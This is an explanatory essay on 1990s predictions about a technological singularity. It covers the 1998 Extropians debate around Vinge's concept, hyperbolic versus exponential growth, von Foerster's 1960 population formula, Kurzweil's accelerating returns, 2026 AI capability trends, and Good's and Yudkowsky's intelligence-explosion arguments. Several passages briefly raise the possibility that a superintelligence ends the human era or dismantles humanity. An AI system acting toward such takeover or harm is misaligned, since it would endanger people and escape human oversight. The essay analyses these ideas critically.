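# Early predictions about life after a technological singularity

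## What "singularity" meant, and the 1998 debate about what follows it

A technological singularity is the creation of minds far more intelligent than any human, and the break in history that would follow. In the 1990s a small group of writers, most of them on an email list called Extropians, argued about what would come after such a break. Four predictions recur in their writing: change would keep accelerating, humans would be unable to understand the new minds, the new minds would not raise humans to their own level, and the new minds' intelligence would grow very fast.

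The writers used their terms loosely. Here, a *superintelligence* is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every intellectual task. A program that can only play chess does not qualify, even if it beats everyone. A *posthuman* is a being, of human or machine origin, whose abilities far exceed those of present humans. An *upload* is a human mind copied from the brain and run on a computer; nobody has made one. A *hard takeoff* is a transition to superintelligence that takes hours to months, and a *soft takeoff* takes years to decades.

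Two kinds of growth recur throughout the argument, and people tend to call both exponential. Strictly, *exponential growth* has a constant doubling time. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every two years reaches 2 after two years, 4 after four and 1,024 after twenty. In *Predictions from Philosophy?* (1997), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the usual examples of the day: scientific knowledge had doubled every 10 to 20 years since the Second World War, and processor speed was doubling about every 18 months.

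*Hyperbolic growth* has doubling times that shrink. If the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, a quantity that starts at 1 reaches 2 after two years, 4 after three and 8 after three and a half. It passes any given number before the fourth year ends, because 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4. With t in years, this curve is 4/(4 − t), which has no value at t = 4. An exponential curve with a constant doubling time of two years is 2^(t/2), which is finite on every date. Exponential growth happens at a rate proportional to the quantity's current size, and hyperbolic growth at a rate proportional to the square of that size.

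Mathematicians call a point like t = 4 a singularity. SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* compares the technological sense with this one and with the singularity that physicists' models place at the center of a black hole. In all three senses, an equation stops giving meaningful results. No real quantity becomes infinite, so anyone who fits a hyperbolic curve to real-world data should expect the fit to fail before the predicted date.

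### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word "singularity" entered the subject in 1958, in the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's obituary for his colleague John von Neumann. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever-faster progress of technology. In his paraphrase, humanity seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity" in its history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The remark did not involve superhuman minds. The British statistician I. J. Good introduced that idea in 1965, when he argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

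Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, joined the two ideas. He came to them partly through a problem he faced in writing fiction. In an early statement reproduced in Singularity Weblog's *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, he complained that the prospect of a singularity made it impossible to extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future. He said that an author who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead had to put a nuclear war in between, so that the world would still be intelligible.

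Vernor Vinge gave the idea its standard form at a symposium that NASA sponsored in March 1993. That version circulates online as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993). Its abstract predicts that within thirty years people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that shortly after that the human era will end. Later writers constantly quoted the two sentences that make this prediction. *Technological Singularity* (1993), the slightly changed magazine version, lists several routes to the singularity. Computers might "wake up", as might large networks together with their users. Interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that the users counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain directly. The last two routes are forms of *intelligence amplification*, which means making humans smarter.

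Vinge distinguished his idea of the singularity from von Neumann's, which he thought referred to normal progress. For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and without it there would be a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed. He was much less definite about what would come next, and raised both human extinction and humans becoming their own successors as possibilities.

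### Hanson's discussion

The Extropians were transhumanists, people who wanted to use technology to get past the limits of human biology. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), a profile of Bostrom, traced such ideas to a "half-crazy Internet ecosystem" and credited him with bringing order to them. By 1998 the Extropians often discussed Vinge's idea. Robin Hanson, an economist then at Berkeley, complained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998) that such conversations ranged so widely that they rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it.

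To remedy this, he limited the discussion to Vinge's version of the concept. He invited 34 people to write comments on it, and 13 did. Vinge replied to them. Then, from 6 to 20 September 1998, Vinge, the commenters and anyone else who wished debated the concept on the Extropians list.

The thirteen commenters were Hanson, Bostrom, the novelists Gregory Benford and David Brin, the Australian writer Damien Broderick, the quantum physicist Michael Nielsen, the philosopher Max More, Anders Sandberg, Eliezer Yudkowsky (a self-taught theorist of AI), Alexander Chislenko, Peter McCluskey, Mitchell Porter and Damien Sullivan. The 21 who did not comment included Good, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the physicist Freeman Dyson, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler. The discussion is therefore a good guide to what enthusiasts and their closest critics believed in 1998,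 but a poor guide to the different views of scientists at large. Vinge observed in his replies that most people he met balked at the idea of a machine equal to a human. The commenters mostly did not contest that idea, and instead attacked his claim that nobody could know what superhuman minds would be like.

Under this pressure he boiled his position down to two points, and repeated them several times:

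1. If technical progress continues for another few years, the creation of superhuman intelligence is a plausible outcome.
2. Once such intelligence existed, progress would take forms that are "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier advances were.

Vinge's core claim leaves out much that readers of the 1993 essay might have considered central. It includes nothing about how fast the change would go, what would happen to humans, or anything becoming infinite. Vinge separately denied to Benford, Broderick and McCluskey that he meant infinity, and he conceded to McCluskey that the suggestion of something "going infinite" was probably the greatest weakness of the name. He had borrowed the word to describe a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description has to take over. He was still making this distinction seven years later, in the slides of his *Talk for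 Accelerating Change 2005* (2005). Accepting his core claim therefore doesn't commit a reader to hyperbolic growth or any other particular curve.

Hanson found the retreat frustrating. Posting explicitly as a participant rather than as editor, he granted that Vinge no longer seemed to mean "unknowable" literally. The remaining issue was timing. Hanson wrote that most thoughtful people would agree that a billion more years of technology might produce superhuman machines and a world very hard to imagine now. Vinge's radical claim was that the machines would appear within a few decades and then transform the world within a few years. Hanson wanted an argument for that claim, and he did not think Vinge had given one by admitting that the transition might also be slow.

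He did not get it in the form he wanted. *Singularity: Vinge responds* (Vinge, 1998) was posted to the list on 16 September. Vinge began by complaining that talk of his idea usually spread to quite different things. He then made the two points and said that they left the form of the post-human environment entirely open. For planning purposes, he distinguished three scenarios: no singularity (or none that anyone could recognise), a hard takeoff, and a soft takeoff. Speed thus varied between scenarios, though he rated a very hard takeoff the most likely.

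Half an hour later Hanson gave up, in a post that appears in a collection of fifteen from the debate by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). He concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean just that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Vinge's dramatic opinions about dates and speeds, Hanson wrote, were not part of the concept, and Vinge was not willing to defend them. This is a little unfair, because Vinge had offered a reason to expect speed, an analogy with the way human thought outran natural selection. But the analogy supplied no rate, and an economist needed one before he could test anything.

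### One word, many claims

Bostrom had anticipated this problem a year earlier, when another list member, Dan Clemmensen, defined the singularity as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless. In a reply headed *Re: Black Goo*, Bostrom (1997) pointed out that this definition makes the event relative to the observer. If one person found a way to make a meaningful prediction about the future of intelligence, no singularity would occur for that person, even if change accelerated immensely and computing power exploded.

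In his comment for Hanson, Bostrom separated three claims that the word "singularity" could refer to. *Verticality* is the claim that technology will at some point develop so fast that a graph of progress against time becomes almost vertical. *Superintelligence*, as he used the term there, is the claim that someone will create superhuman artificial intelligence. *Unpredictability* is the claim that people can foresee nothing beyond a certain date, except perhaps what follows directly from physics. Vinge seemed to believe all three. Bostrom asked what we should say if superhuman machines arrived and progress went vertical, but people had predicted the result fairly well. We could say that there had been no singularity, or that there had been one and Vinge had been wrong about its nature. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question and wanted it settled so that people would stop talking past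 each other.

Vinge's reply to him largely settles what "singularity" meant. He called Verticality "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence. He kept Superintelligence as his first point and a milder form of Unpredictability as his second. The milder form matters because the writers often merged two claims. One is that humans could not understand a superintelligence's thoughts (*incomprehensibility*). The other is that humans can know nothing useful beforehand about the world after the singularity. Someone can accept the first and reject the second, as Bostrom was ready to do.

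In his comment, Broderick passed on Sandberg's own division of the word's meanings. In the *transcension*, people turn into something more than human, by augmentation or uploading, and become completely different and unknowable. The *prediction horizon*, or wall, is the date after which people cannot predict or understand much of what happens because it is too strange; Vinge said that this was part of what he had wanted to convey. In the *inflexion point* sense, progress follows an S-shaped curve, steepening and then flattening, and the singularity is the moment when the curve is steepest (halfway to the ceiling on the standard logistic curve). Anyone who uses the word this way expects change to slow down after the singularity, contrary to the prediction that it would keep accelerating.

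Michael Lorrey gave the term another meaning in the open debate. He argued that the singularity is a horizon that people never reach, because as they grow more intelligent they also see further ahead. Vinge agreed that a person who became greater than human might well see it that way. He still preferred "singularity", because "horizon" suggested a change of the sort that flexible human minds had absorbed before, and that the traveller who arrives is the same one who set out. He compared the change to a four-cell embryo growing into a child, which could be described as enhancing the embryo, though that description would leave out nearly everything of interest.

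Damien Sullivan argued the opposite, that the singularity had already happened. Money, writing, law and prices let people combine into firms that achieve what no individual could. He had heard that no one person fully understood a Boeing 747, and he said that a chief executive's decisions rest on superhuman amounts of prior processing. Vinge had heard a similar argument at an AI conference in 1982, when someone in the audience told him that this version of the singularity took place centuries ago. Whether Sullivan is right depends on whether a company counts as an intelligence or only as an arrangement of human ones, and he conceded that the consciousness in it is not superhuman. But his argument does show that Vinge's second point is easy to satisfy, because modern industry comes close to being "less understandable than advances of the past".

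Yudkowsky's later classification has lasted better than any of these because he sorted arguments, while the others had mostly sorted definitions. In a 2007 post on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he had helped to found, he described three schools and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one.

- *Accelerating Change*. People expect the future to change about as much as the past did, but technology feeds on itself and so speeds up. The strong claim is that it follows smooth curves, typically exponential, which allow fairly precise forecasts of when new technologies will arrive. Yudkowsky named the inventor Ray Kurzweil as an advocate.
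- *Event Horizon*. Human brains have produced all progress so far, and a future that smarter minds shape will differ in kind. The strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, since to know what a superhuman mind would do one would have to be at least as smart. This is Vinge's school, and by Yudkowsky's account the original meaning.
- *Intelligence Explosion*. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence closes a loop. The strong claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. Good and Yudkowsky himself belong here.

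Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, extending Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict 2099 contradicts two of the strong claims. The strong Event Horizon rules out such forecasts, and under the strong Intelligence Explosion, progress departs from the old curve as soon as machines do the research. Yudkowsky also returned to the inflexion point, which an old Extropian FAQ had used to define "singularity", and dismissed it as a definition without an argument.

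The conflict matters for the four predictions because a writer who claims that nobody can know anything about the world after the singularity cannot consistently predict that its inhabitants will decline to help humans, or that change there will keep accelerating. Anyone defending the four predictions together needs the weaker claim that humans could not understand a superintelligence's thoughts but could know some facts about its behaviour.

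People never agreed on a single meaning. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) found models ranging from conceptual sketches to detailed economic theories of growth. *Models of singularity* (2011) distinguished self-improving technology in general, an intelligence explosion, and the mere emergence of superintelligence. Some of the people closest to the subject then dropped the word. In *Past developments and present capabilities*, the opening chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom set aside "the miscellaneous notions sometimes gathered under the rubric of 'the singularity'". According to AISafety.info, an introductory site on the field, AI alignment researchers no longer use the term much.

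### Mitchell Porter's coin

By the last days of the 1998 debate, some participants had turned to parody. On 18 September Yudkowsky posted a mock scripture in which the singularity appears to each man in terms of his own profession, and each trusts his own field above all others. Porter's post, "Singularity secrets revealed", followed on 20 September, Australian time, and is the last in the collection by Finney and colleagues.

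Porter was happy to announce that he had discovered what would actually happen at the singularity. A superintelligence really would be fundamentally incomprehensible to human beings, and it would not *uplift* them, which means raise them to a higher level of intelligence. Whether it would leave them entirely alone remained uncertain. He had further findings:

- Change does not stop after the singularity but continues to accelerate forever.
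- A "big win" in intelligence awaits the first uploads or human-level AIs.
- A superintelligence would not start growing in all directions at just below the speed of light.
- Humans, or something they make, can and probably will achieve superintelligence within decades.
- Bostrom's singleton thesis is correct. (A *singleton* is a world with a single decision-making power at the highest level.)

The post was a joke. Porter explained in its first sentence that he had listed the various possibilities and flipped a coin, so the post has no value as evidence, even of what he believed. He was making fun of his own earlier proposal. In his comment for Hanson, he had seriously suggested that people collect every singularity scenario, find the assumptions on which they differ, and turn each assumption into a question that forms one axis of a large table. The post of 20 September reads like that table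 with the answers filled in by chance, Porter's way of saying that two weeks of argument had not produced a better method of answering the questions.

Other people on the list had answered several of these questions in earnest. Vinge had written in 1993 that superhuman minds would create still more intelligent ones on a still shorter time scale, and in 1998 he said that his intuition still favoured the strong version of unknowability, though he had no decisive argument for it. The "big win" was Yudkowsky's idea, and Hanson described his analysis as resting on a few such wins. More had objected that human-level AI would not lead quickly or automatically to anything far smarter. Yudkowsky replied in *Singularity Analysis* that this was the best objection anyone had raised, and his attempt to meet it grew into a separate work, *Coding a Transhuman AI*. Bostrom suspected that the world after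 the singularity might not contain several independent competitors, but he took the side that lost Porter's toss on expansion into space, expecting a superintelligence to send out a sphere of colonisation at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. On uplift, Yudkowsky, the most ardent advocate of the singularity among the thirteen, wrote that he did not know whether singularities upgrade mortal races or take them apart for spare atoms.

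## Change that keeps accelerating

Porter's coin toss favoured change that accelerates forever after the singularity. People who seriously held that view were usually combining two claims, that change will speed up until superintelligence arrives and that it will keep speeding up forever afterwards. Historical evidence bears on the first claim, because humans will still be doing the research and running the firms during that period. It bears much less on the second, and anyone who agrees with Vinge that old models fail at the singularity cannot use those models to predict what follows.

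Some writers argue that change will keep accelerating because a quantity they track has grown faster and faster so far. Others point to a cause of the acceleration that they expect to keep working. Vinge used both arguments in 1993. He based his forecast of superhuman intelligence on the "amazingly steady curve" of computer hardware, but relied on an analogy with evolution to predict what would follow.

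### The population formula of 1960

The trend argument has had one unusually clean test. It began in November 1960, when Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American physicist, and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a formula for world population in *Science*. Fruit flies in a bottle compete for food, so crowding slows their population growth. The three guessed that because people communicate and cooperate, a larger human population might feed and protect itself better, and so grow faster. In their formula, the percentage growth rate therefore rises roughly in proportion to the number of people. This means the number added each year rises roughly with the square of the population, which makes the growth hyperbolic.

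They fitted the idea to 24 estimates of world population covering about two thousand years, and got

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the date in years. At t = 2026.87 the formula divides by zero. That is the middle of November 2026, and they picked Friday the 13th, von Foerster's birthday.

The formula divides 179 billion by the number of years left before the fatal date, raised to the power 0.99. In the middle of 1960, 66.37 years were left, so the divisor is 63.6 and the population is 2.8 billion. The table compares the formula's results for three dates with United Nations estimates.

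| Middle of | Formula | Real population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 2000 | 7.0 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2020 | 28.6 billion | 7.9 billion |

The formula's error of about 14% in 2000 is respectable for a forecast made forty years earlier. By 2020 it was off by a factor of more than three. In October 2026, a month before the population was supposed to become infinite, TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) put the actual population at about 8.3 billion.

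The formula had looked very reliable. The three calculated that Charlemagne, with the evidence available to him, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They gave their own date a margin of 5.5 years. But such a margin measures only how precisely the data determine the date if the formula is right, and doesn't account for the possibility that the formula will stop applying.

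The economist Javier Birchenall looked back at the formula in *Science* in 2026. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) quotes his finding that it did better than conventional projections, which kept underestimating growth in the 1960s and 1970s. Even if a curve predicts better than the alternatives for decades, it can still fail to show what happens next.

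### Why the fit broke

Writers date the break anywhere from the early 1960s to 2000, largely because they look at different things. Joel Cohen, a mathematician and biologist quoted in the Slovenian article *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*, looks at the population growth rate, which he says peaked in the early 1960s. Other estimates put that peak in 1968, at about 2.1% a year. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the visible divergence to the late 1970s. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) says population began to fall behind the curve around 1993.

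These dates are compatible. The formula implies a growth rate of 0.99 divided by the years remaining, which gives 1.5% a year in 1960, 2.1% in 1980 and nearly 3.8% in 2000. Actual growth was faster than this in the 1960s and fell below it during the 1970s, but the earlier excess kept the total population above the curve for some years longer. By 2020 the formula required growth of more than 15% a year. Roughly a quarter of all people are women of childbearing age, so about three in five of these women would have had to give birth every year, even if nobody died.

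Biological limits would eventually have ended the growth von Foerster described, but population growth slowed long before reaching them. In his loop, more people produced better technology, which led to more people. Technology kept improving after 1960, but it no longer led to more births. In his 1998 comment for Hanson, Sandberg explained that parents need fewer children when they expect their children to survive and expect a pension in old age, and that family planning and education for women also reduce births. He noted that most models by then projected that population would level off at around 11 billion. He concluded that a complex growth process need not go on indefinitely, because its nature can change.

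Von Foerster would probably not have been surprised. His paper called for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold population steady by cutting the birth rate to about half. No world authority ever set one up, but the global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to IBTimes UK. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, argues that the paper was tongue-in-cheek and that von Foerster expected some such limit to appear. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) similarly argues that the real implication was that a pattern many centuries old was about to end.

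The hyperbolic pattern may not have been very old. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) refitted the data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He plotted 1/N, the inverse of the population, because hyperbolic growth then appears as a straight line sloping down to zero. The line is close to straight from about 1800 to 2000, and his full fit for this phase starts in 1700. Before that, population followed a much slower curve. The switch around 1693 roughly quadrupled the number of people added each year, and he attributes it to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

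After 2000, Yakovenko's points bend away from zero. His refit had moved the date of infinity to 2030, and to follow these points he replaced the time remaining, (2030 − t), with √((2030 − t)² + 32²). Far from 2030 the added 32² makes almost no difference, so the two curves fit the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries about equally well. Near 2030 the original curve goes to infinity, while the modified one peaks at 8.23 billion and then declines. Someone in 1900 could not have told from the data which curve population would follow. The peak already looks doubtful because the 8.3 billion reported for 2026 exceeds it, although Yakovenko fitted World Bank figures, which are slightly lower than the UN's.

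In Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, Birchenall argues that von Foerster treated temporary demographic changes as timeless laws. His best example is an imaginary observer in 200 BCE who, by extending Neolithic trends, would have expected the world to reach today's population by the year 1000.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil gave the trend argument its best-known form in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He argued that technology is an evolutionary process in which each stage speeds up the next by supplying better tools, and its success attracts more money. He concluded that the overall rate of progress was doubling every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Counting each of the ten decades at the rate reached by its end gives 10 × (2 +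 4 + 8 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years.

For computing, he made the stronger claim that the rate of exponential growth was itself growing exponentially. The number of calculations that a given sum of money could buy had doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle, and every year by the end.

Doubling times shrink in both Kurzweil's curve and von Foerster's, but only von Foerster's reaches infinity. His curve is hyperbolic, so the doubling time halves with each doubling, and infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. Kurzweil's curve is a double exponential, in which the doubling time halves after a fixed number of years. If it halves every thirty years, for example, only a finite number of doublings fits into any period, however long, so the curve becomes extremely steep but the quantity is finite on every date. Kurzweil placed his singularity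 at the point where change would be too fast for unaided people to follow, and no date in his equations corresponds to von Foerster's division by zero.

In 1998, Peter McCluskey argued that the singularity idea was useful because it moved ordinary people from a straight-line picture of the future to an S-shaped one, but he complained that the name encouraged others to turn the S into a sudden vertical jump. An S-curve is very hard to recognise in its early stages. In the standard logistic version, a quantity at 1% of its ceiling is only 1% below the exponential curve it seems to be following. At 10% of the ceiling it is 10% below, which is well within the error of most historical data, and at half the ceiling it is 50% below.

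Kurzweil accepted that each technology follows an S-curve, growing fast and then leveling off, but he argued that another technology then replaces it, so the chain as a whole keeps growing exponentially. His chart of computing covered five technologies, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits, and therefore four replacements in one industry. That is decent evidence that a fifth replacement might come, but very weak evidence that there will always be another.

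Alexander Chislenko, another of the 1998 commenters, criticized the choice of what to chart. He recalled that people first plotted population. When population growth slowed, they plotted energy consumption, and when that slowed too, they looked to expansion into space. They turned to computer memory and speed before expansion into space had time to slow. He thought this was natural because the most exciting quantities at any time are those just about to peak, and people looking back from such a moment see all of history as preparation for that one explosion. Chislenko also recalled calculating with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

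Computing soon gave both Kurzweil and Chislenko some support. Processor clock speeds stopped rising quickly in the mid-2000s because faster chips ran too hot. Total computing power kept growing, as manufacturers ran many processors in parallel. Sandberg had suggested in 1998 that the industry might turn to massively parallel machines if smaller components arrived late. Kurzweil could argue that a new technology had replaced an exhausted one, as his law required, though Chislenko could object that his opponents had changed the chart again.

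### Steps instead of a curve

Hanson offered a different reading of the same history in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000). He took estimates of world production going back two million years and found that a few plain exponentials, one after another, fitted them well. Bostrom later gave Hanson's doubling times in *Superintelligence*: 224,000 years for hunter-gatherers, 909 years for farming societies and 6.3 years for industrial ones. (The last is the pace of the industrial mode taken alone. The world economy as a whole has grown more slowly, because it is still a mixture of farming and industry.)

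On this reading, growth runs at a steady percentage for a very long time, then jumps to a rate 100 to 250 times higher. Someone living between jumps would see no sign of the next one in the data. Hanson thought the pattern weakly suggested another jump, and one of similar size would produce an economy that doubled in about two weeks. Two past jumps are little evidence to predict a third from. Even if one came, the model implies that growth would then have a new constant doubling time, however short, rather than accelerate endlessly.

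### What AI measures show in 2026

The curves that attract the most attention in 2026 measure AI itself. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tests them on tasks that skilled people have been timed on. It then estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025.

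METR's doubling time was about 196 days over the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Doubling times also shrink in Kurzweil's law and von Foerster's formula, but later figures give less support for extrapolating that pattern. A correction in March 2026 lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In May, the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave a doubling time of 4.2 months on a stricter version of METR's measure, which requires a model to succeed 80% of the time. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, gave roughly four months. The methods differ, so the comparison is rough, but a doubling time that dropped once and then settled at around four months fits these numbers at least as well as one that keeps falling.

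METR may be unable to settle the matter with its present tests. It put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours. World population visibly departed from its curve, but METR's tests reached their limit before showing any such change, so the data are little help in judging whether progress has since sped up or slowed down.

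Epoch AI, a research group, combines scores from many tests into a single Capabilities Index, which has no such ceiling yet. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at around 15 points a year. An update in September 2026 put the rise since September 2024 at 14 points a year. GPT-5 scored 150 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 thirteen months later, a pace of about 16 points a year. The index therefore shows one change of speed followed by a fairly straight line, which looks more like a small version of one of Hanson's jumps than like Kurzweil's ever-steepening curve. However, the points are a statistical construct, and steady gains in points could accompany accelerating gains in what a model can usefully do.

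Both measures support the claim that AI has advanced quickly toward superintelligence. But they have the same weakness as population counts when used as evidence about what happens afterward, because all the data come from before superintelligence.

### Vinge's argument from mechanism

A mechanism can in principle reach where a trend cannot, if the cause of the speed-up survives the break. Vinge's candidate was simulation. In his 1998 reply to Bostrom, Vinge laid it out as a history:

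- Before humans, life adapted by natural selection. This is a kind of simulation, but it runs only as fast as the real world, because the organisms have to live and die to produce a result.
- Humans can run simulations in their heads. They imagine the fall and stay away from the cliff. Adaptation became faster by several orders of magnitude.
- Humans are now building devices that run simulations faster than brains can. He thought it plausible that the resulting speed-up would look almost vertical from the human side.

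Vinge's analogy alone implies just one more jump. Only his further claim in 1993, that greater minds would create still greater ones at an ever faster pace, applies to what happens after that jump.

Hanson restated the argument as a testable claim, that rates of progress increase with the speed of the processors involved, and found two facts against it. Progress sped up greatly over the hundred thousand years before the twentieth century, while the processors, human brains, ran at the same speed. During the twentieth century, computers became enormously faster, but the growth of world production hardly changed.

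Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, answered him the same day, in a post that Finney and colleagues preserve. He doubted that Vinge meant anything so simple. Computer simulations could also be larger and more exact than anything in a human head, he said, citing the chess machine Deep Blue, which examined billions of positions. He replied to the first fact that many things affect progress, and powerful computers might still add to them. To the second, he replied that simulation tools don't matter much until they pass a threshold, and the world's computers might still be too feeble to show up in the growth figures. He suggested comparing their total power with that of all human brains. On the trends of the time, he expected computers to make up most of the combined power within a few decades, and then to exceed humanity's share by factors of thousands, millions and billions. If they also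 had problem-solving methods as good as people's, problem-solving ability might grow by a similar factor.

Hanson replied that this was a plausible way to think about growth, but that it did not lead to Vinge's conclusion. If growth depends on total computing power, and computing power keeps growing at its usual rate after it comes to dominate the economy, the economy would double perhaps every two years. That would be extraordinary by historical standards, but it is still steady exponential growth, and Hanson was not sure it was fast enough for Vinge.

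Hanson's facts defeat the simple version of the argument, and his own growth modes reinforce them, since people had the same kind of brain through hunting, farming and industry. Finney's threshold survives, but if computers below it have no visible effect on growth, then past growth is no evidence of what computers above it will do. The argument must then rely on the mechanism alone, without support from the trend, and the mechanism's effect depends on how hard each further improvement in intelligence is to find.

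### Acceleration without end

The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford wrote in his comment for Hanson that a simple "resistive term" makes any singularity non-singular, and that there always is one. He meant that nothing works perfectly. The 32² in Yakovenko's population formula likewise keeps it from reaching infinity. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search* (2018) makes the familiar point that exponential growth of any population on a single planet must eventually stop.

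A superintelligence need not stay on one planet, so the limits on endless growth are larger than Earth's. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts, and the Sun gives off roughly 20 trillion times as much. A civilisation that started at today's rate and doubled its energy use every two years would need the Sun's entire output after 44 doublings, or 88 years. Another 37 doublings, or 74 years, would take it past the output of a hundred billion stars, about as many as a large galaxy contains. It could not reach that many stars in time, because even light needs some 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way.

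Greater efficiency would not postpone the collision by much. A machine that did a million times more with each unit of energy would gain about 20 doublings, or forty years at one doubling every two years. Efficiency cannot keep doubling either, because quantum mechanics limits how many operations per second a given amount of energy can support.

Once a civilisation fills the space it has reached, its growth depends on how fast it spreads. Even if it spreads at the speed of light, its volume grows only with the cube of time, so each doubling takes longer than the last. After 1,000 years of expansion the next doubling takes 260 years, and after 10,000 years it takes 2,600. The civilisation would still add more territory each year than the year before, so its growth would accelerate in a weak sense for a very long time. The acceleration Kurzweil and von Foerster had in mind, in which doubling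 times shrink, would have ended early. Eventually even the weaker acceleration would stop, because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach.

Even change that consists only of new thoughts would eventually need territory. Writing about immortality in 1993, Vinge observed that a mind that stayed at the same capacity would, after a few thousand years, look more like a repeating tape loop than a person. To keep changing, it would have to grow, and a growing mind needs matter and energy.

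## Explosive growth of intelligence

A mind could become far more intelligent than any human long before it reached the limits set by energy and distance. The fourth prediction is that the first superintelligences would do this very quickly by improving their own design. Vinge took the idea from Good, who had argued for it in a single paragraph.

### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. With its unstated steps filled in, his argument runs as follows:

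1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is one of the intellectual activities at which it surpasses people.
3. It can therefore design better machines than people can. Since people designed it, that includes a machine better than itself.
4. The better machine is also a better designer, so it can repeat the step, and so can each of its successors.
5. Intelligence therefore explodes and leaves human intelligence far behind.

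Good did not expect the first ultraintelligent machine to be easy to build. He thought people would first have to learn more about the human brain or human thought, and he spent most of the paper on meaning, memory and the cells that might store them. But he thought that once such a machine existed, an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

The last step of Good's argument doesn't follow from the others. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of intelligence, and its successors score 150, 175 and 187.5, each gaining half as much as the one before. If this pattern continues forever, every machine designs a better one, but none reaches 200. The argument also includes no assumption about how quickly each machine designs the next. If each generation took a century, growth would be too slow to call an explosion.

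### Recursive Moore's law

Yudkowsky proposed a timetable for the growth of intelligence in 1996, during an argument with Hanson on the Extropians list. Yudkowsky had asked how superhuman minds could reach some intermediate level and stop there, when a smarter being is better at inventing still smarter ones. Hanson replied that the answer depends on how the difficulty of getting smarter grows with intelligence. The difficulty might grow so fast that smarter beings would take longer to make each improvement, and he thought people knew far too little to rule this out.

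Yudkowsky argued that computer power would go to infinity four years after computers match human researchers. Computer power doubles every two years, he reasoned, and once the researchers are themselves computers, it doubles every two *subjective* years, meaning years as the researchers experience them. Each doubling makes the researchers twice as fast, so the next takes half as much calendar time. He wrote that they would not even have to become smarter, because "recursive Moore's Law" could outpace any task, however its difficulty scaled.

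Two days later, in a post to the list titled *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996) announced a web essay called "Staring into the Singularity", which spelled out the idea. In the essay, human-equivalent computers take two years to double computer speed. They then run on the new machines and think twice as fast, so their next two subjective years of work take one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, and so on, so computer speed grows hyperbolically.

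This argument does not resolve Hanson's objection, because it assumes that every doubling takes the same two subjective years of work, which Hanson had questioned.

To include his doubt in the model, suppose each doubling of speed makes the next one harder, so that it takes *d* times as many subjective years. The first doubling takes two years. The second takes 2*d* subjective years, but the researchers now think twice as fast, so it takes *d* calendar years. Each doubling therefore takes *d*/2 times as many calendar years as the one before.

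| *d* | Length of successive doublings, in years | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 … | infinite speed after 4 years |
| 1.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 … | infinite speed after 8 years |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 … | steady exponential growth |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 … | each doubling slower than the last |

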